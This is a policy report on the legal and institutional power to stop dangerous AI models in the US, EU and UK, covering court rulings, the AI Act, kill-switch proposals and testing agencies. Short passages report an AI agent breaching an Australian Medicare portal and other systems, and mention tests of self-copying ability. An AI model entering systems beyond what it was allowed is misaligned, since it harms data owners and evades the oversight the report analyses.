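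Supporters of state laws reply that there is no national rule to replace them. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and New York largely copied it. The two laws share a definition of catastrophic risk. Davis Polk's *New York Joins California* notes that New York's office can also accept federal standards for incident reporting in place of its own. This evidence comes from only two states, and their reporting deadlines already differ, but so far there is little sign of the chaos predicted in the December order.

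States can also try different approaches. If New York's financial regulator turns out to be better than California's emergency office at questioning developers, Congress could learn from that. But neither state is testing a stop order, so Congress can't learn from them how well one would work.

The case for preemption is much stronger if Congress replaces the state duties with federal ones that are at least as demanding. A company would then answer to one well-informed regulator. If Congress preempted SB 53 without replacing it, no public body would have a legal right to the information that California now receives.

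### Zoning and data centre moratoria

Local governments often decide whether a company can build the data centre that trains an AI model, though they have no say over what the model can do. A zoning map shows which uses a town allows on each piece of land. If the zone permits data centres, a developer only has to meet standards such as those for height and noise. If it does not, the developer needs a new zoning classification or a special permit, and elected officials usually vote on it after a public hearing. The town may also control the water supply.

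A moratorium suspends these decisions for a fixed period while the town writes new rules. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month pause on building did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. State legislatures can still limit what towns do, because local governments get their powers from the state.

In August 2025, the city council of St. Charles, Missouri, voted unanimously for a one-year moratorium on considering new data centres. A developer had proposed one on about 440 acres near the city's drinking water wells and would not name the company that planned to use it. Residents objected, and the developer had already withdrawn its application when the council voted.

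That is a real power to say no, and residents could see who used it. But a company refused by one town can apply to the next. In the same month, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, refused to annex the site of Project Blue, a large data centre. Annexation would have given the project city water. The developer redesigned it to need less water and continued outside the city limits. One refusal may delay a training run, but stopping it would take refusals almost everywhere, which the federal AI Data Center Moratorium Act would impose.

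Zoning law deals with a building's effects on its surroundings, such as noise, traffic and demand for water and electricity. A town council that rejected a data centre because it feared superintelligence would therefore be much easier to defeat in court than one that rejected it because local wells might run dry.

### How courts limit agencies that lack a clear law

Judges have no general power to stop a dangerous model on their own initiative. Someone has to bring a case, and the most likely plaintiff after a stop order is the company that received it.

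The first is how judges read statutes. For 40 years they accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, under a rule called *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what the law means. That weakens agencies' attempts to fit AI into older laws. The Commerce Department, for example, could not win the dispute over Claude Fable 5 merely by showing that its reading of "export" was reasonable. Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to define a term, as the AI Kill Switch Act does. Congress also exempted most export control decisions from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging federal agencies. A plaintiff such as Legion LegalTech therefore has fewer arguments.

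Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to make decisions of vast economic and political significance. The doctrine would probably apply if a President used the Defense Production Act, a law for directing production, to halt the training of frontier AI models.

The government would reply that national security is different, and the Supreme Court has not fully settled whether it is. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), the Court ruled that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not allow the President to impose tariffs. Six justices agreed on the result, but only three relied on the major questions doctrine. The ruling at least shows that judges can still read a statute closely after the President declares an emergency.

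Supporters of the doctrine say it returns large decisions to elected legislators. In AI policy, it would restrain a President who wanted to punish a company, but it would equally restrain one who faced a real danger that Congress had never dealt with. Congress could solve both problems by passing a clear statute.

The First Amendment protects speech, but it is uncertain how much of an AI model counts as speech. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Model weights are a harder case because nobody can read them the way programmers read code. In May 2025, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

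If higher courts decide that a model's output is protected speech, a company could argue that an order blocking a release is a prior restraint, a ban on speech before anyone has heard it, which judges very rarely allow. An order aimed at a model's ability to break into computers would be more likely to survive than one aimed at the opinions it expresses. Courts could also block disclosure laws. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they treated controversial content. A developer might use that ruling against SB 53, though the state could answer that safety tests are matters of fact.

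### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The First Amendment also forbids officials from punishing a company for its views, and this was central to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the dispute began when the Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

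On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. At 3:47 pm on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. The formal supply chain risk designation followed on 3 March.

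The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond before the penalties took effect. She also found that the designation did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk and that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott the company.

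Much of the ruling rests on the government's own documents. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The Pentagon first argued that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation. But Anthropic has no access to the models once they are on military systems, so the Pentagon later dropped this argument and said instead that it feared a sabotaged update. The day after the designation became final, the Pentagon official who had written the memorandum emailed Anthropic to say that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. That email is hard to reconcile with a sincere belief that the company was a saboteur.

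Lin's order leaves the government free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully and choose another supplier, but bars it from using "the empty invocation of national security" to punish a critic. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers.

Challenges under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, go directly to the D.C. Circuit, which ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that officials "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to prevent uses the Pentagon considered necessary and authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude from its systems and to bar its use in defence work.

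The judges disagreed about whether a supply chain risk requires bad intentions. The law lists acts such as sabotaging a system or manipulating its design. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority gave "manipulate" a neutral meaning, roughly to arrange or control skilfully, and looked at "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was worried about "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that the majority's reading makes a supplier a risk simply for being willing to enforce contract terms that the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

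CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in court, but its worry about other suppliers is reasonable because many software companies openly restrict how customers use their products. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary where Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. The ruling shows that *Loper Bright* gives companies only limited protection. The judges interpreted the statute themselves, as they now must, and still gave the government a broad power. They also said the Pentagon was owed "more deference" on the security assessment itself.

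On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks they probably will, because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, so the September decision is still the latest ruling. Lin's ruling against the contractors' boycott and the President's blanket order to agencies also stands unless a higher court changes it.

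Neither case involved a stop order, and Anthropic could keep training and selling its models throughout, but the courts' interim rulings matter for any company that receives one. Lin suspended the penalties in March, within weeks of the designation. The D.C. Circuit refused to do the same in April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference during an active military conflict. The AI Kill Switch Act would send challenges to the same court. A company that lost its main product overnight could show much greater financial harm than Anthropic did, but if officials cited an urgent threat to national security, it might still wait months for a decision with its model switched off.

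## Who can stop a model in the European Union and the United Kingdom

US officials have had to use laws written for other purposes, and judges may reject that use. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 expressly lets officials have a general-purpose model taken off the European market. The United Kingdom has a respected government team for testing models, but no AI law that lets anyone act on its findings.

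### How the EU can withdraw a model

National authorities enforce most of the AI Act. According to the law firm Orrick (2024), the European Commission, the EU's executive, alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models and delegates the work to its AI Office. The strictest of these rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

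The first power, under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, lets the European Commission demand the technical documents that developers have to keep, and anything else it needs to check that a developer is complying. Each request must state its legal basis, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

The Office can test the model under the European Commission's *Article 92* if the documents are not enough or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult a board on which every member state has a seat, but does not need the board's consent. The developer must then give access through an API (the connection customers' software uses) or by sharing source code. The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests, and a panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by sending the Office a formal alert.

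Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request that a developer obey the rules, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses, or that withholds documents or access, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion.

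Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but the article sets no such condition for withdrawing a model. To act quickly, the Commission could argue that it may have a model withdrawn without testing it first. The developer would reply that the harshest measure can't require the least evidence. EU law also requires official measures to be proportionate, so a court would probably want strong evidence on either reading.

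The Office can also open a "structured dialogue" with the developer to reach a settlement, and the Commission can make any resulting promises legally binding. Under EU rules, the promises that Anthropic made to Commerce in June could have become part of a formal decision.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, but did not change this date. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the Office has used its powers in the first four months, because the Act doesn't require it to announce an information request or a structured dialogue.

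The Commission has much less power before release. SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, an annotated copy of the law, defines "making available on the market" as commercial supply for use in the EU, whether or not customers pay. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A company that trained a model in Texas and gave it only to its own staff there would have a good case that the AI Office had no authority over the model.

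### Who the AI Office answers to

The AI Office is part of the Commission and is not a separate legal entity. Its staff answer to a commissioner, and the commissioners answer together to the European Parliament. Members of the Parliament can question a commissioner about a model and can refuse to approve the Commission's accounts. Their strongest sanction is a vote of censure, which needs two-thirds of the votes cast and removes every commissioner, even if the complaint is about one decision on one model.

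Developers, at least, have more precise control through the courts. A company has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul a decision, and the judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The decision stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

Other people have far weaker rights in court. A business that had built its product on a withdrawn model, as Legion LegalTech did with Fable 5, would have to show that the decision concerned it "directly and individually", a test that few outsiders pass. Someone who thinks the Office should have withdrawn a model would have an even weaker case, because under Article 93 the Commission "may" act but does not have to. They could complain to the European Ombudsman, who can criticise the Commission but not overrule it.

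Member states have influence but no veto. Each government nominates a commissioner, but EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from governments. The Office consults a board before testing a model, but can go ahead even if the board objects.

A voter's influence is weakest between the Parliament and the Commission. A voter who believes that the AI Office ignored a clear warning can vote for a different member of the European Parliament, but that member can't dismiss the responsible commissioner, and the voter and the member may not know which official made the decision. Unlike members of the US Congress, members of the European Parliament generally can't introduce legislation, so a voter who wants a stronger law needs them to persuade the Commission to propose an amendment to its own powers.

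This distance also has the advantage of making it harder for a government to punish an AI company for its politics. The government would need to win over a Commission it doesn't control, and then defend the decision before judges from other countries.

### What the UK's AI Security Institute can do

The British government has mostly chosen not to regulate models. A minister, Baroness Lloyd, told the House of Lords in January that "the vast majority of AI should be regulated at the point of use", according to a transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026). Under that approach, the medicines regulator deals with AI in medical devices and the financial regulator with AI in banks, but neither is responsible for the underlying model.

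The AI Security Institute fills some of that gap. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in October that its specialists independently test the most advanced systems (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The Institute has no statutory powers, so it can test only what developers agree to share, and it can't delay a launch or fine anyone. It can tell a company about a flaw, publish its findings and warn ministers.

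This arrangement works as long as developers value the Institute's tests or want good relations with the government. It is weakest when a company expects a bad result, because it then has the most reason to withhold its model. Narayan told Parliament that "we cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks, but the Institute still relies on them for access.

### The British shutdown amendment

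In June 2026 some members of Parliament tried to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to give ministers the power to stop AI. The bill updates the rules that protect essential services from hacking. Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, worked on the amendment with a campaign group and had support from more than ten MPs of several parties, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

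The text of the amendment, new clause 12, appears in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). It would have let ministers make regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre or an AI system running in one. The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- Something had compromised the security or operation of an important computer network.
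- An AI system used or deployed by a data centre had caused or contributed to this.
- The result was a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services or severe harm to human life.

Like the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress, the clause applies only once trouble has started. A minister could not have used it against a model merely for showing a dangerous ability in a test, or to halt a training run because of what the finished model might do. Shutting down a data centre in an emergency would, however, also have stopped any training inside it.

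The clause was stronger on accountability than on prevention. The Secretary of State would have had to explain the order to Parliament within seven days, a deadline that Lieu's bill lacks, and try to arrange a debate in both Houses. Data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment and rehearse a shutdown, which would have made staff more likely to know how to carry one out in an emergency.

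The High Court could have confirmed, changed or cancelled a minister's requirements, and could have ordered compensation. However, the clause tied this review to the minister's enforcement powers, such as closing premises or switching off systems when an operator had broken the rules or was about to. It did not mention an appeal against the original shutdown order. An operator that obeyed the order would presumably have had to use ordinary judicial review, in which judges look mainly at whether a decision was lawful and rational. It might therefore have had a narrower remedy than an operator that refused to comply.

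UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* shows that the Commons passed the bill on the day of the debate and that it reached the Lords on 17 June. The bill did not include the clause. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones then proposed a similar power in the Lords, calling it a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

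In September the UK government rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for dangerous AI. It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the same model was still available or being developed elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report.

That is a good argument against relying on a British switch to prevent dangerous AI from existing, but not against using one in the emergency Sobel's clause describes. If an AI agent running in a data centre near London is disrupting the electricity grid, switching it off would remove one source of the attack and give British officials time to defend the network, even though a copy in Virginia might continue the attack.

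### The government's own plans

In early September, UK ministers were exploring powers to limit access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). They would not support Sobel's separate bill to ban the development of superintelligence, but they did not rule out narrower measures, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

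On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment to the cyber bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. The details are to follow in secondary legislation after consultation with industry.

A critic, Smith (2026), reads the amendment much more broadly, arguing in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models, and penalise those that refuse. If a British energy company used an American model, the American developer could fall under the bill as a "critical supplier". On that reading, the amendment would give Britain its first legal right to information from inside a frontier developer. It would still be a power to inspect, and its extent would depend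 on later regulations.

Smith also objects that the government introduced the amendment so late that Parliament had almost no time to examine it. This complaint is fair whatever the merits of the policy. Sobel's clause at least set out its trigger and safeguards in the text, while the government's version leaves much of the detail to regulations, which Parliament can normally accept or reject but not amend.

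Clause 43 of the bill might also allow a shutdown. It lets ministers give directions to regulated organisations, which would include data centre operators, for reasons of national security. In February the Liberal Democrat MP David Chadwick proposed adding an explicit power to make these organisations "remove, disable or modify" hardware or software, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43* (2026). Without that wording, a minister could still try to order an operator to disconnect a model, but the operator could dispute whether the clause allowed it.

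None of this was law by early December. The Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and the bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

A dedicated AI law is further away. A parliamentary committee called for one in September, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In a speech on 30 November, he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

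In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

Putting the compact first makes some sense for a country whose people mostly use models built abroad. But G20 agreements do not bind their members, so even a successful compact would not give British ministers the power to stop a model. Parliament would still have to pass a law, and until it did, Britain would have only its current powers in an emergency. Ministers could work on the compact and the law at the same time, and Britain might find it easier to ask other countries to accept binding rules if it had already done so itself.

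### A dangerous model released from California

Suppose a developer in San Francisco releases a model on a Monday and runs it entirely on American servers. On Wednesday, researchers show that the model can guide an untrained person through taking over a water company's pumps. The developer thinks the researchers are exaggerating and keeps the model online.

| | European Union | United Kingdom | United States |
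|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Express power to have the model withdrawn | No AI law that covers it | Export law, if access counts as an export |
| Likely speed | Probably weeks | However long it takes to persuade the company | Hours |
| Who decides | The Commission | The company, after a minister asks | The Commerce Secretary |
| Who loses access | Customers in the EU | Nobody, unless the company agrees | Foreign nationals, and perhaps everyone |

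The Commission would have the clearest legal power to act but a slow procedure. EU product rules, which the AI Act applies to these cases, normally give a company at least 10 working days to comment before a decision against it. Officials can skip this step in an urgent case, and an attack on the water supply should qualify. They would still want evidence that could hold up in court, and to gather it they might need to request documents, consult the board and test the model. Commerce did much less before it acted against Fable 5, which helps explain why it was quick and why its decision was so hard to defend.

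Commissioners are also more independent than US cabinet secretaries. But the Commission negotiates trade agreements and tries to attract AI investment to Europe, so it would have other reasons to hesitate before confronting an American company. The officials who judge whether a model is dangerous work for the Commission.

In London, the AI Security Institute might confirm the danger within days, particularly if the company had already given it access. The minister would then ask the company in San Francisco to stop the model. If it refused, the closest thing to a stop order would be the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets the government make temporary emergency regulations, including bans on particular activities. These lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve them. A threat to the water supply could meet the Act's definition of an emergency, but ministers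 would have to show that the danger was imminent and that ordinary law was inadequate. They might be able to make British internet providers block the service, but they could not make the company switch off its American servers.

The EU can apply more pressure because it has a larger market and can fine a company on its worldwide turnover. A developer might fix the model worldwide rather than maintain a separate European version, or it might leave the EU market. Smith cites Centre for the Governance of AI research that found developers delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, compared with the United States. Smith blames regulation, but Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, so that law cannot explain the British delays.

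The fastest way for users in the United Kingdom or the European Union to lose access to the model would be a letter from the US government. Such an order cut off British users of Fable 5 four days before the June debate on the cyber bill, and no British minister had any part in the decision. In the debate, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, cited the order as a warning about depending on foreign technology. A similar letter might stop the dangerous model in Europe within hours, even if it stayed online for Americans.

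## How public bodies gain or lose the ability to oversee AI

The European Commission has the legal power to have a dangerous model withdrawn, but its officials must first find out that it is dangerous. That takes governance capacity, which consists of legal power, information, technical staff, computing resources, money and independence.

Suppose an agency wants to know whether an unreleased model could help an amateur make a chemical weapon. It has to learn that the model exists and get access to it, preferably without the safeguards, because they can hide what the model is able to do. It needs chemists and programmers to design a test. It also needs a lot of computing power, since an AI agent can spend hours on one task and testers repeat each task many times. If the result is alarming, the agency needs the legal power to act, and enough independence to report the result even when a minister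 or a company doesn't want it to.

An agency that lacks just one of these things may get little use out of the others. The right to demand a company's documents is little help if nobody at the agency can understand them, and excellent engineers can't test a model that its developer won't share. Money can fill some gaps by paying for staff and computing power, but it can't make an unwilling company cooperate or a minister publish bad news.

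### The American, British and European testers

| | US center (CAISSI) | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office's safety unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Small, with an acting director | More than 100 technical staff | 36 in July 2026 |
| Money | Up to $10 million a year | About $80 million a year, and a further £120 million announced in October | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Access to new models | Companies agree to give it | Companies agree to give it | The Commission can demand it |
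| Published work | Stopped publishing its test reports by August 2026 | Regular reports and research papers | Mainly guidelines and a code of practice |
| Main change since 2025 | Closer White House control | Lost early access to one model, then won a promise of future access | Gained enforcement powers |

The American center has the least money, although most of the leading developers are American. It has changed its name twice since the start of 2025. The Trump administration renamed President Biden's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

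The center's leadership has been just as unstable. The administration hired and fired a director within days in April, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). The head of the center's parent institute has filled in since.

Congress gave the center up to $10 million for 2026. In June a House committee unanimously approved a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the center into law, authorise $20 million a year for it, and limit how many "critical technical experts" it may hire. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate bill. Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew the right amount, according to Roll Call's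 *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). These sums are small for the office that the head of Commerce's export bureau named as responsible for analysing frontier models.

By August, members of Congress were asking why the center had stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed. Some work still appears through partners. In October, the company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of chemistry tests meant to help agencies judge a model's risks, through a partnership with the center (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). But publishing a test is different from publishing the government's own findings about particular models. Scale also has a conflict of interest because Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of the company in 2025.

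The center is also becoming less separate from the White House. The administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. Supporters argue that the move could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money, while critics fear that officials could alter or suppress its findings.

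Both could be right. Testers are more useful to a President who hears from them directly, but everyone else needs a reason to believe that politics did not shape the results. Publishing the results would help because outside researchers could then try to reproduce them, but the center has stopped publishing while its staff are moving closer to the President.

Britain's AI Security Institute is in much better shape, with more than 100 technical staff, including former OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees. It has published research in *Science* on how AI models persuade people. It also found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, match the hacking ability of the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks how models have improved since 2023 at tasks such as simplified versions of copying themselves onto other computers. Officials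 can use this record of change over time, which a single pre-launch test cannot provide, to decide how urgently to act.

The European Commission's powers to enforce the EU AI Act began in August 2026, when the unit that evaluates models had 36 people, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Eight think tanks have asked for 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Few companies build models powerful enough to fall under the strictest rules, so a team of 36 is less inadequate than it sounds. But Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no law to enforce, has roughly three times as many technical staff.

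On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, is still unhappy with the standard of enforcement. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, also cites a New York Times investigation which found that shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement.

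### How the British testers lost access to a model

In June a British minister said in a House of Lords debate that the Institute had been one of the few bodies able to examine Mythos and Fable before their launch. Three months later it could not test Anthropic's latest model because the company did not submit it. This caused fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier AI, according to Ruberry (2026) in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

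The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until US officials had examined them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traces the request to Cairncross's office. An American official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. That concern is reasonable for a model that can find flaws in software, but Cairncross also helps to manage the American testers.

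By 12 October, Britain had again secured a promise of early access. Narayan, the AI minister, had reportedly lobbied for it, but warned that a country using other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

The Institute had the staff and money throughout, but it had no right to see the model, and no amount of British funding could have given it one. A British law requiring tests before a model goes on sale in the UK would give the Institute more leverage, but a company could choose not to sell there, and the US government could still forbid the company to share the model.

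### The Medicare breach and late disclosure

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

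During those months, Australian officials had no reason to check what the agent had accessed or whether other government websites had the same weakness. The delay seems to have done little damage in this case, but officials would have learned just as late of a breach that exposed millions of medical records.

A delay like this can include both the time a developer takes to notice what its agent has done and the time it then takes to tell anyone. Reporting deadlines shorten only the second part, because they normally start when the company learns of the incident. To shorten the first, developers have to monitor their agents better, or the organisation that runs the portal has to spot the intruder itself. The victim of a breach can sometimes report it sooner than the developer, as Hugging Face did when it reported the July attack on its systems a week before OpenAI.

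Australian privacy law requires organisations to report serious data breaches, but only if they hold the data. A hospital that doesn't notice an AI agent has been in its records can't report it, and the law doesn't require the company whose agent got in to do so. The American rules wouldn't fill this gap, because California's incident reports go to a state office and the bills in Congress would send reports to US departments. Australia would then depend on American officials as well as OpenAI to learn of such incidents. It could instead require any company doing business in Australia to report when one of its agents enters an Australian system without permission.

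European officials made a similar complaint in July. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, said the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from "a company blog post", according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. The Commission could not enforce requests for information then. It can now, but it still has to know that there is something to ask about.

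### How Congress built and lost its own experts

Legislators who rely on an agency for technical advice will struggle to tell when the agency is wrong. Congress faced this problem around 1970, when members had to vote on supersonic airliners and missile defences while the executive branch employed most of the experts. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to work for it alone.

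Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed the Office whichever party was in the majority. When a congressional committee requested a study, the Office's staff brought together outside experts and people with a stake in the subject, and wrote a report that compared the options without recommending one. The Office produced about 750 reports and other assessments. One from 1983 found little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress banned most private employers from using them that way.

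Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 after promising to cut spending, including on Congress itself. They stopped funding the Office, which cost about $22 million a year, and it closed in September 1995. Critics said that its reports often took more than a year, too slow for a legislature, and that other bodies did similar work. Some Republicans also thought it favoured the Democrats, partly because of its sceptical studies of President Reagan's missile defence plans. Others in the party disagreed, and Representative Amo Houghton led an attempt to save it.

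The political scientist Bruce Bimber, in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), argues that the Office survived for two decades by being useful to both parties and not taking sides. That may also explain why so few members fought hard for it at the end. An AI agency that avoids controversy could have the same problem.

Two older bodies took over parts of the work of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions, usually from existing research. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, began trying out technology assessments in 2002 and set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. Its reports have covered AI, and its reputation as an auditor gives it some protection. In 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration, which Congress had asked to study the matter, recommended strengthening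 these two bodies instead of reviving the OTA. But neither has a bipartisan board of legislators devoted to technology, and lobbyists can still be the quickest experts for members to reach.

Obernolte's bill would write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) into law, making it harder for a President to abolish. The bill would protect the center much less against Congress, which could still refuse to fund it. The Office of Technology Assessment closed because Congress stopped funding it, even though the law that created the office is still in force.

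### Pay, changing sides and regulatory capture

Governments can't match what AI companies pay. Ordinary US civil service salaries are capped just below $200,000, and the British institute has advertised senior research jobs at up to about £145,000. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025.

The pay gap doesn't keep everyone away, since the Institute has hired more than 100 technical staff. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, used to work at OpenAI. She told The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that what keeps her up at night is how fast the technology moves compared with governments. People who share that worry may accept a pay cut to work on the problem. But the hiring figure doesn't show who turned the Institute down or how long its best people will stay. A stable organisation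 with interesting work and early access to models can probably recruit people at lower pay. It is harder to see why a researcher would take the same cut to join CAISSI, which has fired one director and lost another within months.

AI could also let a small staff do more. Narayan said that two pilot projects had used frontier models to find more than 1,000 possible weak spots in British government systems. But a regulator that uses frontier models for its own work becomes a customer of the companies it oversees.

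Regulators that hire from industry gain knowledge they can hardly get any other way, but such hiring also raises fears of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Officials can be captured without being corrupt. They may hope for a job at a company, or have spent so long among its staff that they take its view of the world for granted.

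Research on other agencies gives mixed evidence on whether officials go easy on firms that might hire them. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that lawyers who left the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the stock market, for private law firms had generally been tougher enforcers, perhaps because tough cases advertised their skills. So the effect seems to depend on what a future employer rewards. An AI company might want to hire a government tester who found flaws its own staff missed, but it might also prefer one who never delayed a launch.

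There is plenty of evidence that governments depend on AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources for a new British biosecurity lab, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The UK government is putting £100 million into the lab, so the companies' share could be larger than the government's. In June, Anthropic promised American testers staff and computing power. OpenAI has asked US policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support, which could mean it wants competent testing or expects to have a good relationship with the tester.

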